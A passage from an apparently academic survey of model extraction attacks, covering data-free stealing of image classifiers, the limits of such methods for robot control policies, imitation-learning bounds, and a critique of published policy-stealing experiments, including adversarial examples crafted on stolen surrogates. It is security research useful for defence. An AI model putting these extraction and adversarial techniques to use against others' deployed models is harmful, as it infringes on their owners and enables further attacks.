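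Beetham and colleagues compared the methods on the same victim models, which were 95.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 78.0% accurate on CIFAR-100. The table gives the surrogates' accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, probabilities | CIFAR-10, labels only | CIFAR-100, probabilities | CIFAR-100, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 88.1 | 68.4 | 26.5 | 6.9 |
| DFMS | 88.5 | 79.6 | 44.9 | 35.8 |
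| Dual Students | 91.3 | 78.7 | 45.3 | 9.8 |
| DFMS, then Dual Students | 89.4 | 85.1 | 51.0 | 36.4 |

Sanyal and colleagues had reported 85.9% for CIFAR-10 using only the labels returned by a different victim model. Dual Students averages the outputs of its two surrogates to get its figures, which may explain part of its lead.

Surrogates did worse on CIFAR-100, where the best had about 0.65 times the victim's accuracy when the victim returned probabilities and 0.47 times when it returned only labels. Fang and colleagues, who had access to the teacher's gradient, reached 67.7% on the same task with a teacher at 77.5%, a ratio of 0.87. The set-ups differ, but the gap is much wider than on CIFAR-10, so MAZE's finding that extra queries make up for a missing gradient may not extend to harder tasks. Beetham and colleagues themselves describe data-free methods as very limited on more valuable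 problems.

Data-free surrogates were more useful for preparing further attacks on the victim. Beetham and colleagues used a Dual Students surrogate, trained with probabilities, to make slightly altered CIFAR-10 images, and 91.0% of them fooled the victim. The rate was 55.0% for images made on a separate model that was trained on the victim's own data but not on its outputs. Micaelli and Storkey had found a similar effect in distillation. They altered real SVHN images step by step until the student's predicted class changed, then compared the probabilities that student and teacher gave to the new class. These differed by 0.09 on average for the data-free student and by 0.64 for one distilled on real images. In both cases the generator had concentrated the training inputs near the boundaries between classes, where small alterations matter most, but a policy that returns torques has no such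 boundaries.

Some classifiers return probabilities and, to explain each answer, a gradient that shows which parts of the input mattered. *MEGEX* (2021) describes an attack on these classifiers in which the attacker can pass the gradient to the generator instead of using extra queries to estimate it.

Later work has mostly tried to use fewer queries and less informative answers. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, observed that existing generators often produce images that the surrogate already classifies with confidence, and designed losses that instead spread images evenly along the victim's class boundaries. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes another labels-only method that reuses earlier images to reduce costs. It also notes that data-free extraction has worked beyond images,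 on recommender systems. A recommender chooses from a catalogue that its users can usually see, so an attacker can still tell what a valid input looks like.

### Searching without a gradient

In *Black-Box Ripper*, Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues (2020) do not compute gradients through the victim. They train a generator on unrelated images and then leave it unchanged. To obtain an image for a given class, they draw 30 random vectors, turn them into images and query the victim. They keep the ten vectors whose images receive the victim's highest confidence for that class, and replace the rest with randomly altered copies of those ten. They repeat this for at most ten rounds, then add the best image to the surrogate's training set.

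The search helped most when the available images were poor. In one test, the victim classified CIFAR-10 with 82.5% accuracy. With pictures from only six classes of CIFAR-100, the surrogate reached 69.9%, while Knockoff Nets reached 36.4% with the same pictures. In another test, the victim classified ten species of monkey with 77.4% accuracy, and a surrogate trained on images from a generator of celebrity faces still reached 69.4%. Bărbălău and colleagues set no limit on queries, and a single training image can take more than 200 queries.

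The search has no obvious target when the victim returns torques, a problem it shares with the certainty reward in Knockoff Nets. The generator also needs valid inputs to train on.

### The generator's fixed interval

DFME and MAZE need no images, but the attacker does need to know the valid range of input values. In both, the generator's last layer applies the hyperbolic tangent, $x = \tanh(h)$, which turns any number $h$ into one between −1 and 1. Truong and colleagues note that a victim might accept only inputs within a set range, and Kariyappa and colleagues call a query outside it invalid. The small steps used to estimate the gradient could push $x$ out of range, so both attacks apply them to $h$ instead.

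A single interval suits pixels but not Hopper's inputs, which have no common scale. A generator confined to the interval from −1 to 1 could not produce the strong policy's average torso height or forward speed. The attacker needs the input range, meaning a separate centre and width for each of the 11 inputs. Zhuang and colleagues later adapted DFME to control policies, but it failed on them.

Removing the limit on generated inputs is riskier for a policy than for a classifier. Micaelli and Storkey did not confine their generator to valid images, and worried that it might drift into regions where the teacher had never trained. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 classify most random noise as a bird or a frog, and a student soon learns to do the same, which is probably why the generator did not drift. Numerical outputs lack this protection because two networks can differ more and more as their inputs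 become more extreme. Fang and colleagues found that when the student learned too slowly, the generator drifted towards abnormal inputs on which the student's and teacher's outputs were extremely different. For tasks with an output at every pixel, they recommend a logarithmic loss, which rewards the generator less for each further increase in the difference.

An outsider may be able to learn the range from someone who knows the equipment. In *Stealing Black-Box Functionality Using The Deep Neural Tree Architecture*, Teitelman, Naeh and Mannor (2020) attacked a simulated electronic chip with 18 pins and one output. Some pins register only on or off, while others take a continuous voltage of up to 10 volts. The chip has five modes, such as multiplying two inputs or looking up a value. The attacker does not know these functions but knows which voltages would make the chip malfunction, because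 they assume an expert could supply the safe limits. The attacker draws queries evenly between those limits. The surrogate is a decision tree that separates the modes, with a small neural network at the end of each branch.

Most of these queries were wasted even though the range was known. Teitelman and colleagues report that the two pins that switch the input and output on are both active in only a quarter of random queries. Half of those fall into the first mode, a quarter into the second and an eighth into the third, which therefore receives about 3% of all queries. The attack stops training networks that are already accurate and aims new queries at the others, which they say cut training time by more than a factor of ten. They show plots of the surrogate's predictions for only two modes and give no overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the surrogate copied the whole chip.

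The expert's help is a reasonable assumption for a chip, whose data sheet normally lists safe voltages, and may be reasonable for a controller with standard sensors. But a sensor's limits can be much wider than the values it reports in normal operation. When Kariyappa and colleagues queried victims with uniform noise between −1 and 1, which uses only the range, the copied model reached 0.82 times the victim's accuracy on SVHN but only 0.19 times on traffic signs and 0.11 times on CIFAR-10. Teitelman and colleagues also point out that some physical devices malfunction after a small number of queries, which would rule out an attack that needs millions.

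### Chosen inputs and observed states

A forward difference compares the victim's outputs for two inputs a tiny step apart in a direction the attacker chose. Someone who only watches a running robot cannot arrange such a pair, because the robot's next state follows from its current state and action. If Hopper's foot turns at 5.8 radians per second, its angle changes by 0.046 radians in one time step of 0.008 seconds. That is 46 times the step DFME uses, and the other inputs change at the same time. The observer can work out from a recording how the torques vary along the robot's path, but not how they would change if the torso alone tilted a little further.

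DFMS and Dual Students replace the victim's gradient with a surrogate's, but they still need an interface that accepts generated inputs. An attacker who can only observe the victim could train two surrogates on recordings and compute exactly where they disagree, but could not query the victim at those inputs to learn which surrogate is right.

Even with such an interface, if the victim adds random noise to its torques, the difference between two outputs includes that noise, and dividing by a step of 0.001 multiplies it by a thousand. The Hopper victim does not have this problem because it returns the mean action.

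If an attacker could choose inputs freely and knew their range, gradients would be much easier to estimate for a Hopper policy than for an image classifier. Hopper has 11 inputs, so querying one state and then a small step along each input would give almost the whole gradient in 12 queries, compared with 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image.

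## Theory linking policy extraction to imitation learning

In imitation learning, robotics researchers trained policies on an expert's recorded states and actions long before anyone described this as an attack. The expert is the policy that supplies the recordings, often a person or a slow planner. An attacker who records a policy at work has the same kind of data and wants the same result. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) presented what they call the first extraction attack on deep reinforcement learning, along with a proof that an imitation learning algorithm yields such an attack. The proof does not work as written, but the connection is still useful because imitation learning has theorems about how much worse a copy can perform than the original.

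### The definition and the theorem

The definition sets one bound on rewards and one on actions. Take any sequence of states $s_1, \dots, s_T$, and let $a_i$ and $\hat a_i$ be the actions of the victim and the surrogate in state $s_i$. An attack is a $(\delta, \xi)$ extraction attack if, for every such sequence,

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i, a_i)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i, \hat a_i)\Big]\Big| \le \delta, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[d(a_{1:T}, \hat a_{1:T})\big] \le \xi$$

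Here $r$ is the reward and $d$ is a distance between the two action distributions. Chen and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence for $d$, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. They intend $\delta$ to measure accuracy extraction and $\xi$ to measure fidelity extraction.

They define an $\epsilon$-imitation learning algorithm as one whose surrogate stays within an expected distance $\epsilon$ of the victim on every sequence of states. Let $t$ be the expected number of states in which the two policies act differently. According to the theorem, an attacker with such an algorithm can carry out a $(\delta, \xi)$ extraction attack on three conditions:

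1. The attack and the imitation learner search the same hypothesis class, which is the set of policies they can return.
2. The largest reward the surrogate can collect on $t$ actions is smaller than $\delta$.
3. $\xi \le \epsilon$.

The proof constructs an attack in which the attacker feeds random sequences of states to the victim, records its actions and runs the imitation algorithm on the results, repeating this until the surrogate is good enough. The bound on actions supposedly follows from $\xi \le \epsilon$. The bound on rewards depends only on the $t$ actions where the two policies disagree, because they earn the same reward wherever they act alike. The surrogate's reward on those $t$ actions is at most the largest reward available on any $t$ actions, which is below $\delta$ by assumption.

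### Gaps in the proof

The inequality $\xi \le \epsilon$ is reversed; the proof needs $\epsilon \le \xi$. Suppose the algorithm guarantees a distance of at most $\epsilon = 0.10$ and the definition requires at most $\xi = 0.05$. A surrogate at a distance of 0.08 then satisfies the guarantee but fails the definition. The error is easy to correct, and the experiments set the two values equal.

The proof bounds the difference in reward using only what the surrogate earns in states where the policies disagree. If the victim earns 1 in such a state and the surrogate earns 0, the true difference is 1 but the bound is 0. In the version published in 2021, Chen and colleagues replaced the faulty inequality with an equals sign, which the same example contradicts. Using the largest reward available to either policy would repair the step if rewards were never negative, but in Atari Pong, one of their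 two test tasks, a policy loses a point whenever the opponent scores.

A deeper problem is that the definition does not measure the difference in return, because both sums run over the same states even though a wrong action changes the states that follow. In Cart-Pole, the other test task, the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and earns 1 per step until the pole tips too far or 200 steps have passed. On a fixed sequence of states every action earns 1, so any two policies have equal sums. A surrogate that drops the pole after ten steps therefore satisfies the reward bound with $\delta = 0$, even if the victim balances it for all 200.

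The guarantee for every sequence of states does not solve this problem. It covers the states that the surrogate itself reaches, so the bound on actions still holds, but a surrogate can make one wrong push, act exactly as the victim would from then on, and still let the pole fall. The theorem also assumes most of what the attacker has to achieve, because training on a finite set of recordings does not provide such a guarantee. At best, it gives a low average error on the distribution that the recordings came from.

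The proof also assumes more access than the paper's threat model allows. In the proof, the attacker can feed the victim randomly selected states. In the threat model, the attacker can only run the victim "in the normal environment without manipulating the states" and watch what it does, which produces a different transfer dataset.

Finally, Chen and colleagues take "the same hypothesis class" to mean that the attacker must use the victim's training algorithm. A hypothesis class is a set of functions, such as all those that a network with two hidden layers of 64 units can compute. Four of the five training algorithms in their experiments use two such layers by default, so they search roughly the same class. Adding a third layer changes the class but not the algorithm. The theorem therefore gives no reason to identify the algorithm, and only their experiments support doing so.

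### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, had already analysed what happens when a copy's mistakes change its later states. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be a policy's expected total cost over $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the surrogate's action differs from the victim's in a state drawn from the victim's own episodes. Then

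$$J(\pi_a) \le J(\pi_v) + T^2\varepsilon$$

In a 200-step task like Cart-Pole, a surrogate with an error rate of 0.001 makes an average of $200 \times 0.001 = 0.2$ mistakes on the states of a recorded victim episode. If each mistake affected only its own step, the surrogate would lose at most 0.2 units of return. When the surrogate is in control, however, the bound allows a loss of $200^2 \times 0.001 = 40$ units.

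The loss can be that large. The error rate is an average over the episode, so all the mistakes could fall on the first step. The surrogate would then choose the wrong first action in one episode out of five but match the victim at every other step on the victim's path. If the pole can't be saved after a wrong first action, the surrogate loses all 200 units in a fifth of its episodes, or 40 per episode on average. If the mistakes are instead spread evenly and independently, and the first one still ruins the rest of the episode, the average loss is about 19. So a surrogate that agrees with the victim on 99.9% of recorded states can have a return ratio of only 0.8. For an episode of 1,000 steps, as in Hopper, the same error rate gives a bound of 1,000, which equals the loss from failing at every step, so the bound doesn't exclude even total failure.

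Most systems are more forgiving. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the victim takes over immediately afterwards. If $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the states that the surrogate visits, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi_a) \le J(\pi_v) + u\,T\varepsilon$$

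To see why, suppose the surrogate controls the first few steps of an episode and the victim controls the rest. Giving the surrogate one more step matters only if the two disagree in the state it has reached, and the loss is then at most $u$. Extending the surrogate's control to the whole episode takes $T$ such changes, and their losses add up. If the victim can always recover with a loss of 5 units, the surrogate in the example loses at most $5 \times 200 \times 0.001 = 1$ unit. If one wrong push always drops the pole, $u$ can be as large as 200 and the bound returns to 40.

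### DAgger and the access it needs

Recordings of the victim do not reveal the error rate on the surrogate's own states. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues devised to collect those states. In an attack it would work as follows:

1. Record some of the victim's episodes and train a surrogate on them.
2. Run the surrogate in the environment and note the states it reaches.
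3. Ask the victim what it would do in each of these states, and add the answers to the transfer dataset.
4. Retrain on the whole dataset and return to step 2. At the end, keep the surrogate that performs best in validation.

With unlimited episodes in each round, a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$ is enough for at least one surrogate to satisfy the $uT\varepsilon$ bound, up to a constant, where $\varepsilon$ is the error of the single best policy on the states from all rounds. With a fixed number of episodes per round, the guarantee requires on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds, or 40,000 for 200 steps and $u = 1$, before constants.

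DAgger needs access to the environment, to run the surrogate, and an interface that returns the victim's action for a state the victim is not in. Someone attacking a policy hosted online could have both if a public simulator of the task exists. The attacker in Chen and colleagues' threat model has no such interface. If that attacker could switch control mid-episode, they could run the surrogate for a while and then hand over to the victim. Each handover would reveal the victim's action in one state that the surrogate had reached.

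DAgger queries the victim on every state the surrogate visits, which is wasteful if each query costs money. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analyse a variant called STAGGER that queries only one state from each surrogate episode. They count cost per labelled state, as a query budget does. Their guarantee is better than that of behavioural cloning when a query costs much less than $R/\mu$ times as much as a recorded state-action pair, where $R$ is the largest possible return and $\mu$ plays the same role as $u$. With $R = 200$ and $\mu = 5$, this ratio is 40. On simulated robots with episodes of 1,000 steps, STAGGER matched or beat behavioural cloning on several tasks with half as many labelled states, but gained less on Hopper. A second variant starts from recordings and queries the victim only afterwards, which would suit an attacker who has watched the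 victim before gaining access to its interface.

### When recordings are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that recordings alone go further than the older analysis suggested. They train the surrogate with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to the recorded action. Let $G$ be a policy's expected return, $n$ the number of recorded episodes and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the surrogate's hypothesis class. For a deterministic victim that belongs to this class, with probability at least $1-p$,

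$$G(\pi_v) - G(\pi_a) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/p)}{n}$$

Episode length matters only through its effect on $R$, the range of possible returns. To keep the loss below a fifth of $R$, the attacker needs $40\log(2|\Pi|/p)$ episodes, whether each lasts 200 or 1,000 steps. This holds if one network controls every step, but if each step has a separate policy, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with episode length.

The proof considers whole episodes. Until the surrogate first disagrees with the victim, both have visited the same states, so the probability of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. An episode with a disagreement loses at most $R$ in reward. In the Cart-Pole example, the probability of a disagreement is at most 0.2, so the expected loss is again at most $0.2 \times 200 = 40$, consistent with the bound of Ross and Bagnell. The proof improves the estimate of how many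 recordings are needed to make disagreements rare. If each step can earn up to 1, the number of episodes needed for a loss of fixed size grows in proportion to $T$, rather than $T^2$ as in the older analysis.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no method improves on this dependence for every hypothesis class, even if it can query the victim as DAgger does. Queries can still help in some cases. In one example that Foster and colleagues construct, the victim's first action is very hard to imitate, but a mistake is easy to correct at the next step, and DAgger learns the correction quickly.

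An attacker cannot be sure that the hypothesis class contains the victim. If even the best policy in the class disagrees with the victim at a rate $\varepsilon_0$, ordinary behavioural cloning can incur an extra loss of order $RT\varepsilon_0$ that more recordings do not remove. If the victim draws its actions at random, the loss falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the number of episodes needed can again grow with $T^2$. In Foster and colleagues' experiments on the simulated walking robot Walker2d and the Atari game Beamrider, longer episodes did not increase the loss relative to the victim's return, but they gave each surrogate its victim's architecture so that the class would contain the victim.

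### Continuous actions

The error rate $\varepsilon$ is useless for a policy that outputs torques, because the surrogate almost never matches the victim's numbers exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show this formally in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, using functions whose slope is at most 1. From $n$ exact samples, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of any such function, but the expected share of inputs on which it matches the function exactly is zero. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ gives no useful guarantee. Rounding the torques to a grid does not help in general, because the rounding errors can also compound.

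Their main theorem concerns surrogates that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most some random noise that does not depend on the state. There are control problems in which a learner can reduce the error on the victim's states to $\varepsilon_n$ with $n$ recorded episodes, while every such surrogate, however it was trained, has on at least one of the problems an error in operation of at least

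$$c\,\min\big\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\big\}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply and how sharply the surrogate's response can change. An error that grows by 5% per step grows about 17,000-fold in 200 steps, unless it reaches the cap first.

A one-dimensional version shows the mechanism. Suppose a deviation $x$ from the victim's path develops as $x_{t+1} = \pm 1.05\,x_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ is the control and the attacker does not know the sign. The victim was trained on the real system and cancels any deviation, so its recordings contain none and the attacker cannot learn the sign from them. A surrogate that responds with $u = -1.05x$ cancels the deviation if the sign is positive, but more than doubles it at every step if the sign is negative. Any response proportional to $x$ lets the deviation grow by at least 5% per step for one of the two signs. The theorem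 instead concerns systems that have two or more dimensions and are stable without control, so the surrogate's imperfect imitation causes the instability. In an experiment by Simchowitz and colleagues on such a system, the error in operation rose during training while the error on held-out recordings fell. Random controls did better than every policy they trained.

If the system is unstable without a controller, they prove that the error of any surrogate learned from recordings alone, whatever its form, can double at every step. Hopper falls over without a working policy, so it resembles this case more than the stable one. These are worst cases, though, and Foster and colleagues saw no growth with episode length in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions and can fall. The theorems show that low error on recordings doesn't guarantee a good return, but they don't show that extraction usually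 fails.

There are several ways to avoid this exponential growth in error. An attacker who knows the dynamics can, in principle, consider only surrogates that keep the system stable. Behavioural cloning also avoids it if the victim's recorded states are spread in every direction around its path, which random disturbances can cause.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) adds two more ways to limit the surrogate's error in operation. In action chunking, the surrogate predicts several actions from one state and carries them out before observing the state again. If the system is stable on its own, long enough chunks keep the surrogate's error in operation within a constant factor of its error on the recorded data, regardless of episode length. A robot arm whose built-in controller tracks commanded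 positions can meet this stability condition.

For unstable systems, they propose noise injection. The experimenter adds noise to the victim's actions as the robot carries them out, records the original actions, and mixes these episodes with noise-free ones. On HalfCheetah, a simulated robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as methods such as DAgger that query the expert repeatedly.

Action chunking may help an attacker less than its success in robotics suggests. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) studied 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations and found that the best predictor of a person's action was the observation from ten steps earlier. Chunked policies can reproduce such delays. A neural network that maps the current state to an action has no delay to reproduce, so an attacker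 copying one would not get that part of the benefit.

### Which assumptions an attacker can meet

| Result | Access the attacker needs | Conditions the attacker does not control |
|---|---|---|
| $T^2\varepsilon$ bound | Recordings of the victim | Discrete actions |
| DAgger | Environment, and the victim's answers for chosen states | Cheap recovery from a wrong action |
| Behavioural cloning without extra dependence on length | Recordings of whole episodes | Deterministic victim that the surrogate's class contains |
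| Behavioural cloning with spread-out states | Recordings of the victim | Enough variation around the victim's path, and a victim that stabilises the system |
| Action chunking | Recordings of consecutive actions | System that is stable on its own |
| Noise injection | Power to disturb the robot and still read the intended actions | Smooth dynamics, and a victim that stabilises the system |

An attacker who only watches can estimate $\varepsilon$ by holding back some recordings, and can use a large network so that the class is more likely to contain a close match. They can't check whether the victim's states vary enough, because that depends on directions in which the recordings may show no movement. With a simulator, they can also test the surrogate and discard versions that fail, even if the victim answers no queries. Someone who owns or rents the robot can disturb it, but to read the intended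 action they then need access to the signal between the policy and the motors.

None of these results gives a guarantee for an attacker who sends invented states without ever seeing the victim at work. The bounds start from the error on states that the victim or the surrogate visits, and this attacker can measure the error only on their own queries. But chosen queries can supply the information missing from the recordings in Simchowitz and colleagues' hard problems. The two possible victims there act the same on the recorded path and differently beside it, so one query slightly off the path would tell them apart, though the attacker has to know roughly where the path runs to send it.

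## Experiments that watch a policy in its own environment

An attacker with environment access can run a surrogate and see where it fails without querying the victim again. Two early studies of policy extraction rely on this. In both, the attacker records the victim's states and actions during normal operation, then trains a surrogate partly by letting it act in the same task. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, used the surrogate to prepare further attacks on the victim. Chen and colleagues mainly wanted a copy that matched the victim's return and actions. Behzadan and Hsu published a year before Chen and colleagues, who claim to be the first and cite two other papers by Behzadan but not this one.

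### Imitation with a visible reward

Behzadan and Hsu attacked three policies that balance the pole in a version of Cart-Pole whose episodes last up to 500 steps. One is a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The other two were trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C) and PPO2, a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Both algorithms train a network to output action probabilities, using value estimates to guide the training.

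The attacker knows neither the victim's policy nor its parameters, but has a replica of the environment and sees every reward. The recordings contain 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 (two full episodes) of the victim's steps.

The surrogate learns by Deep Q-Learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), which Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, devised for engineers who have logs of an existing controller but no accurate simulator. The surrogate is itself a Q-network. For each state $s$ and action $a$, $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total reward still to come, with a reward $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma = 0.99$. Pre-training uses only the recordings and minimises a sum of four terms:

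$$J = J_{DQ} + \lambda_1 J_n + \lambda_2 J_E + \lambda_3 J_{L2}$$

The first term compares the value of the recorded action with the reward that followed it plus the estimated value of the next state $s'$:

$$J_{DQ} = \big(r + \gamma\,Q'(s', a^*) - Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

Here $a^*$ is the action that the network currently rates highest in $s'$, and $Q'$ is an older copy of the network, which keeps the target stable. $J_n$ makes the same comparison over ten consecutive steps, and $J_{L2}$ penalises large weights to limit overfitting. The imitation itself comes from $J_E$:

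$$J_E = \max_a\big[Q(s,a) + l(a_v,a)\big] - Q(s,a_v)$$

The margin $l$ is 0 for the victim's action $a_v$ and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the victim pushed left, and the surrogate assigns a value of 50.0 to left and 49.5 to right. Adding the margin raises right to 50.3, so the loss is 0.3. The loss falls to zero once the value of left is at least 0.8 higher than that of right.

Hester and colleagues explain why the method needs both Q-learning and margin terms. The recordings cover few states and usually only one action in each. Each Q-learning update uses the highest value in the next state, so Q-learning alone would spread the arbitrary values of untried actions through the network. The margin term alone would reproduce the recorded choices but leave the values of consecutive states inconsistent, so later reinforcement learning could not build on them.

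After pre-training, the surrogate also acts in the environment and learns from its own experience. The margin still applies to the recordings but not to the new data, so it doesn't train the surrogate to match the victim in states outside the recordings. The surrogate may also come to outperform the victim. DQfD scored higher than the best human demonstration on 14 of 42 Atari games. This helps an attacker who wants a strong policy, but it makes the surrogate a less faithful copy.

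Behzadan and Hsu show the first 100,000 training steps of surrogates given 5,000 recorded steps, and say this was too short to reach an optimal policy. They do not report a final return ratio or a rate of agreement with the victim. According to a companion paper, *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (2019), the DQN victim trained for 100,000 steps in total, the A2C victim for 500,000 and the PPO2 victim for a million. The attacker therefore trained for about as long as the DQN victim's owner had.

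### Attacks prepared on the imitated policies

The first attack trains an adversary, a second DQN that decides at each step whether to leave the victim alone or alter its observation to force the worst action according to the surrogate's values. The adversary receives a reward of -1 for each forced action and, when the episode ends, a reward equal to the return the victim missed. Behzadan and Hsu assume that every attempt to force an action succeeds.

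They measure the damage as regret, the victim's normal return minus its return under attack. The table gives average regret, with the number of forced actions per episode in brackets. The second column comes from the companion paper, where the adversary used the victim's own value estimates.

| Victim | Victim's own values | 5,000 recorded steps | 2,500 recorded steps | 1,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
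| DQN | 491.2 (7.0) | 490.7 (7.1) | 488.1 (8.1) | 486.4 (10.6) |
| A2C | 488.2 (8.7) | 490.9 (8.5) | 487.6 (8.7) | 487.2 (6.2) |
| PPO2 | 490.5 (7.7) | 490.2 (8.7) | 487.2 (7.8) | 477.6 (7.3) |

A regret of 490 means that the pole fell after about ten steps instead of 500. The adversary did almost as well with the imitated values as with the real ones, but this is weak evidence that the imitation was good. Cart-Pole has only two actions, so the worst action is nearly always the push that the victim did not choose, and the adversary sees the victim's choice. The adversary also learns when to attack by training against the victim itself, and because it can force seven of the first ten actions, it hardly needs a surrogate.

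Regret is also close to its maximum of 492 in almost every cell, which leaves little room for differences. In the companion paper, Behzadan and Hsu allowed only five forced actions, and regret was 462.5 for DQN, 268 for PPO2 and 224 for A2C. They did not repeat that test with imitated values.

Their second attack depends more on the surrogate. An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration that changes a model's answer. Like the step with which Papernot and colleagues enlarged their training set, the fast gradient sign method changes every component of the input by the same amount $\epsilon$, here 0.01. It moves each component in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss. In Cart-Pole this tilts the pole's reported angle by about 0.6 degrees, compared with the 12 degrees at which an episode ends. If the altered state changed the surrogate's action, Behzadan and Hsu showed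 it to the victim and counted a transfer if the victim's action changed too. These are the transfers per 500-step episode, averaged over 100 episodes:

| Victim | 5,000 recorded steps | 2,500 recorded steps | 1,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175 | 78 | 3 |
| A2C | 156 | 151 | 22 |
| PPO2 | 174 | 113 | 75 |

With 5,000 recorded steps, the attack changed the victims' actions in about a third of states. With fewer recordings, the figure for the DQN victim fell to 3, which suggests that the recordings mattered, since the attacker had a replica and could see the reward in every case. But each figure comes from a single surrogate, and a successful transfer changes only one push, which may not make the pole fall. The counts also do not show how many altered states changed the surrogate's own action, so the surrogates with fewer recordings may have yielded fewer examples to try.

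Behzadan and Hsu do not compare their results with those from random alterations of the same size, or from a policy trained in the replica without any recordings. The second comparison matters because, as they note, earlier work had found that adversarial examples transfer between policies trained separately in the same environment. They propose randomising the victim's actions within limits as a defence, but do not test it.

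### Guessing the training algorithm from the actions

Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who sees the victim's states and actions but not its action probabilities, architecture or training algorithm. They interpret their theorem as requiring the surrogate to be trained with the same algorithm as the victim, so their attack starts by guessing the victim's algorithm.

The candidate algorithms are DQN, PPO, A2C and two other actor-critic algorithms, ACER and ACKTR. For each one, the researchers trained 50 shadow models (policies used as labelled examples) in Cart-Pole and another 50 in Atari Pong, keeping only policies whose return passed a threshold for the task. They recorded 50 action sequences from each policy, which gave 12,500 sequences per task. They then trained a recurrent network to identify the algorithm from a sequence of up to 200 actions, without the states. In Cart-Pole, 200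 actions cover a whole episode because episodes are limited to 200 steps.

The table gives the percentage of sequences that the network assigned to the right algorithm. Guessing would give 20%. In the last column, the victims had one more hidden layer than the shadow models.

| Victim's algorithm | Cart-Pole | Pong | Cart-Pole, extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 82 | 68 | 72 |
| PPO | 99 | 86 | 65 |
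| ACER | 54 | 99 | 59 |
| ACKTR | 82 | 93 | 66 |
| DQN | 95 | 100 | 96 |
| Average | 82.4 | 89.2 | 71.6 |

The order of the actions carried much of the information. In Cart-Pole, an ordinary feed-forward network averaged 60% accuracy, a support vector machine 46.3% and a random forest 44.6%. ACER was most often mistaken for A2C (28%) and ACKTR (19%). Chen and colleagues attribute the better results in Pong to its six possible actions, since a choice among six gives more information about the policy than a choice between Cart-Pole's two pushes. The Pong actions that most influenced the network's decisions were mostly early upward moves for A2C and early downward moves for ACKTR.

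The figures for the standard models are higher than an attacker could expect. Chen and colleagues split the sequences at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, so nearly every shadow model contributed to both sets. The network could therefore score well by recognising individual policies, which wouldn't help against a real victim absent from its training data. The tests with changed settings are more convincing because they used newly trained victims. Accuracy in Cart-Pole averaged 78% to 80% when the learning rate or the length of training changed, and 71.6% with the extra layer. So the actions reveal something about the algorithm, at least when it is one of five candidates and the attacker can train good policies for the same task.

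An attacker can also classify several episodes and take the most common answer. This helps if the errors vary from episode to episode, but not if a particular victim consistently behaves like a policy trained with a different algorithm.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

For the copying itself, Chen and colleagues use generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), introduced by Ho and Ermon (2016) in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. GAIL trains the surrogate together with a discriminator $D$, a classifier that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the surrogate and not the victim. One round has three steps:

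1. Run the surrogate in the environment and record its states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator to tell these pairs from the victim's recorded pairs.
3. Improve the surrogate by reinforcement learning, with $\log D(s,a)$ as the cost of each step.

The surrogate and the discriminator thus pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_{\pi_a}\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_a}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_v}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi_a)$$

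The last term favours random actions, and Ho and Ermon set it to zero in nearly all their tasks. Suppose a state-action pair makes up 3% of the surrogate's steps and 1% of the victim's. The best discriminator gives it $0.03/(0.03+0.01) = 0.75$, and the cost is $\log 0.75 = -0.29$. With the percentages reversed, the discriminator gives it 0.25 and the cost falls to $-1.39$. The surrogate therefore moves towards states and actions that are more common for the victim than for itself. If the best discriminator gives every pair 0.5, the two distributions are the same.

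Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) addresses the compounding errors of behavioural cloning, which compares actions only in states that the victim visited. When a GAIL surrogate drifts from the victim's path, the discriminator can distinguish the states it reaches from the victim's, and the resulting penalty trains the surrogate to avoid them.

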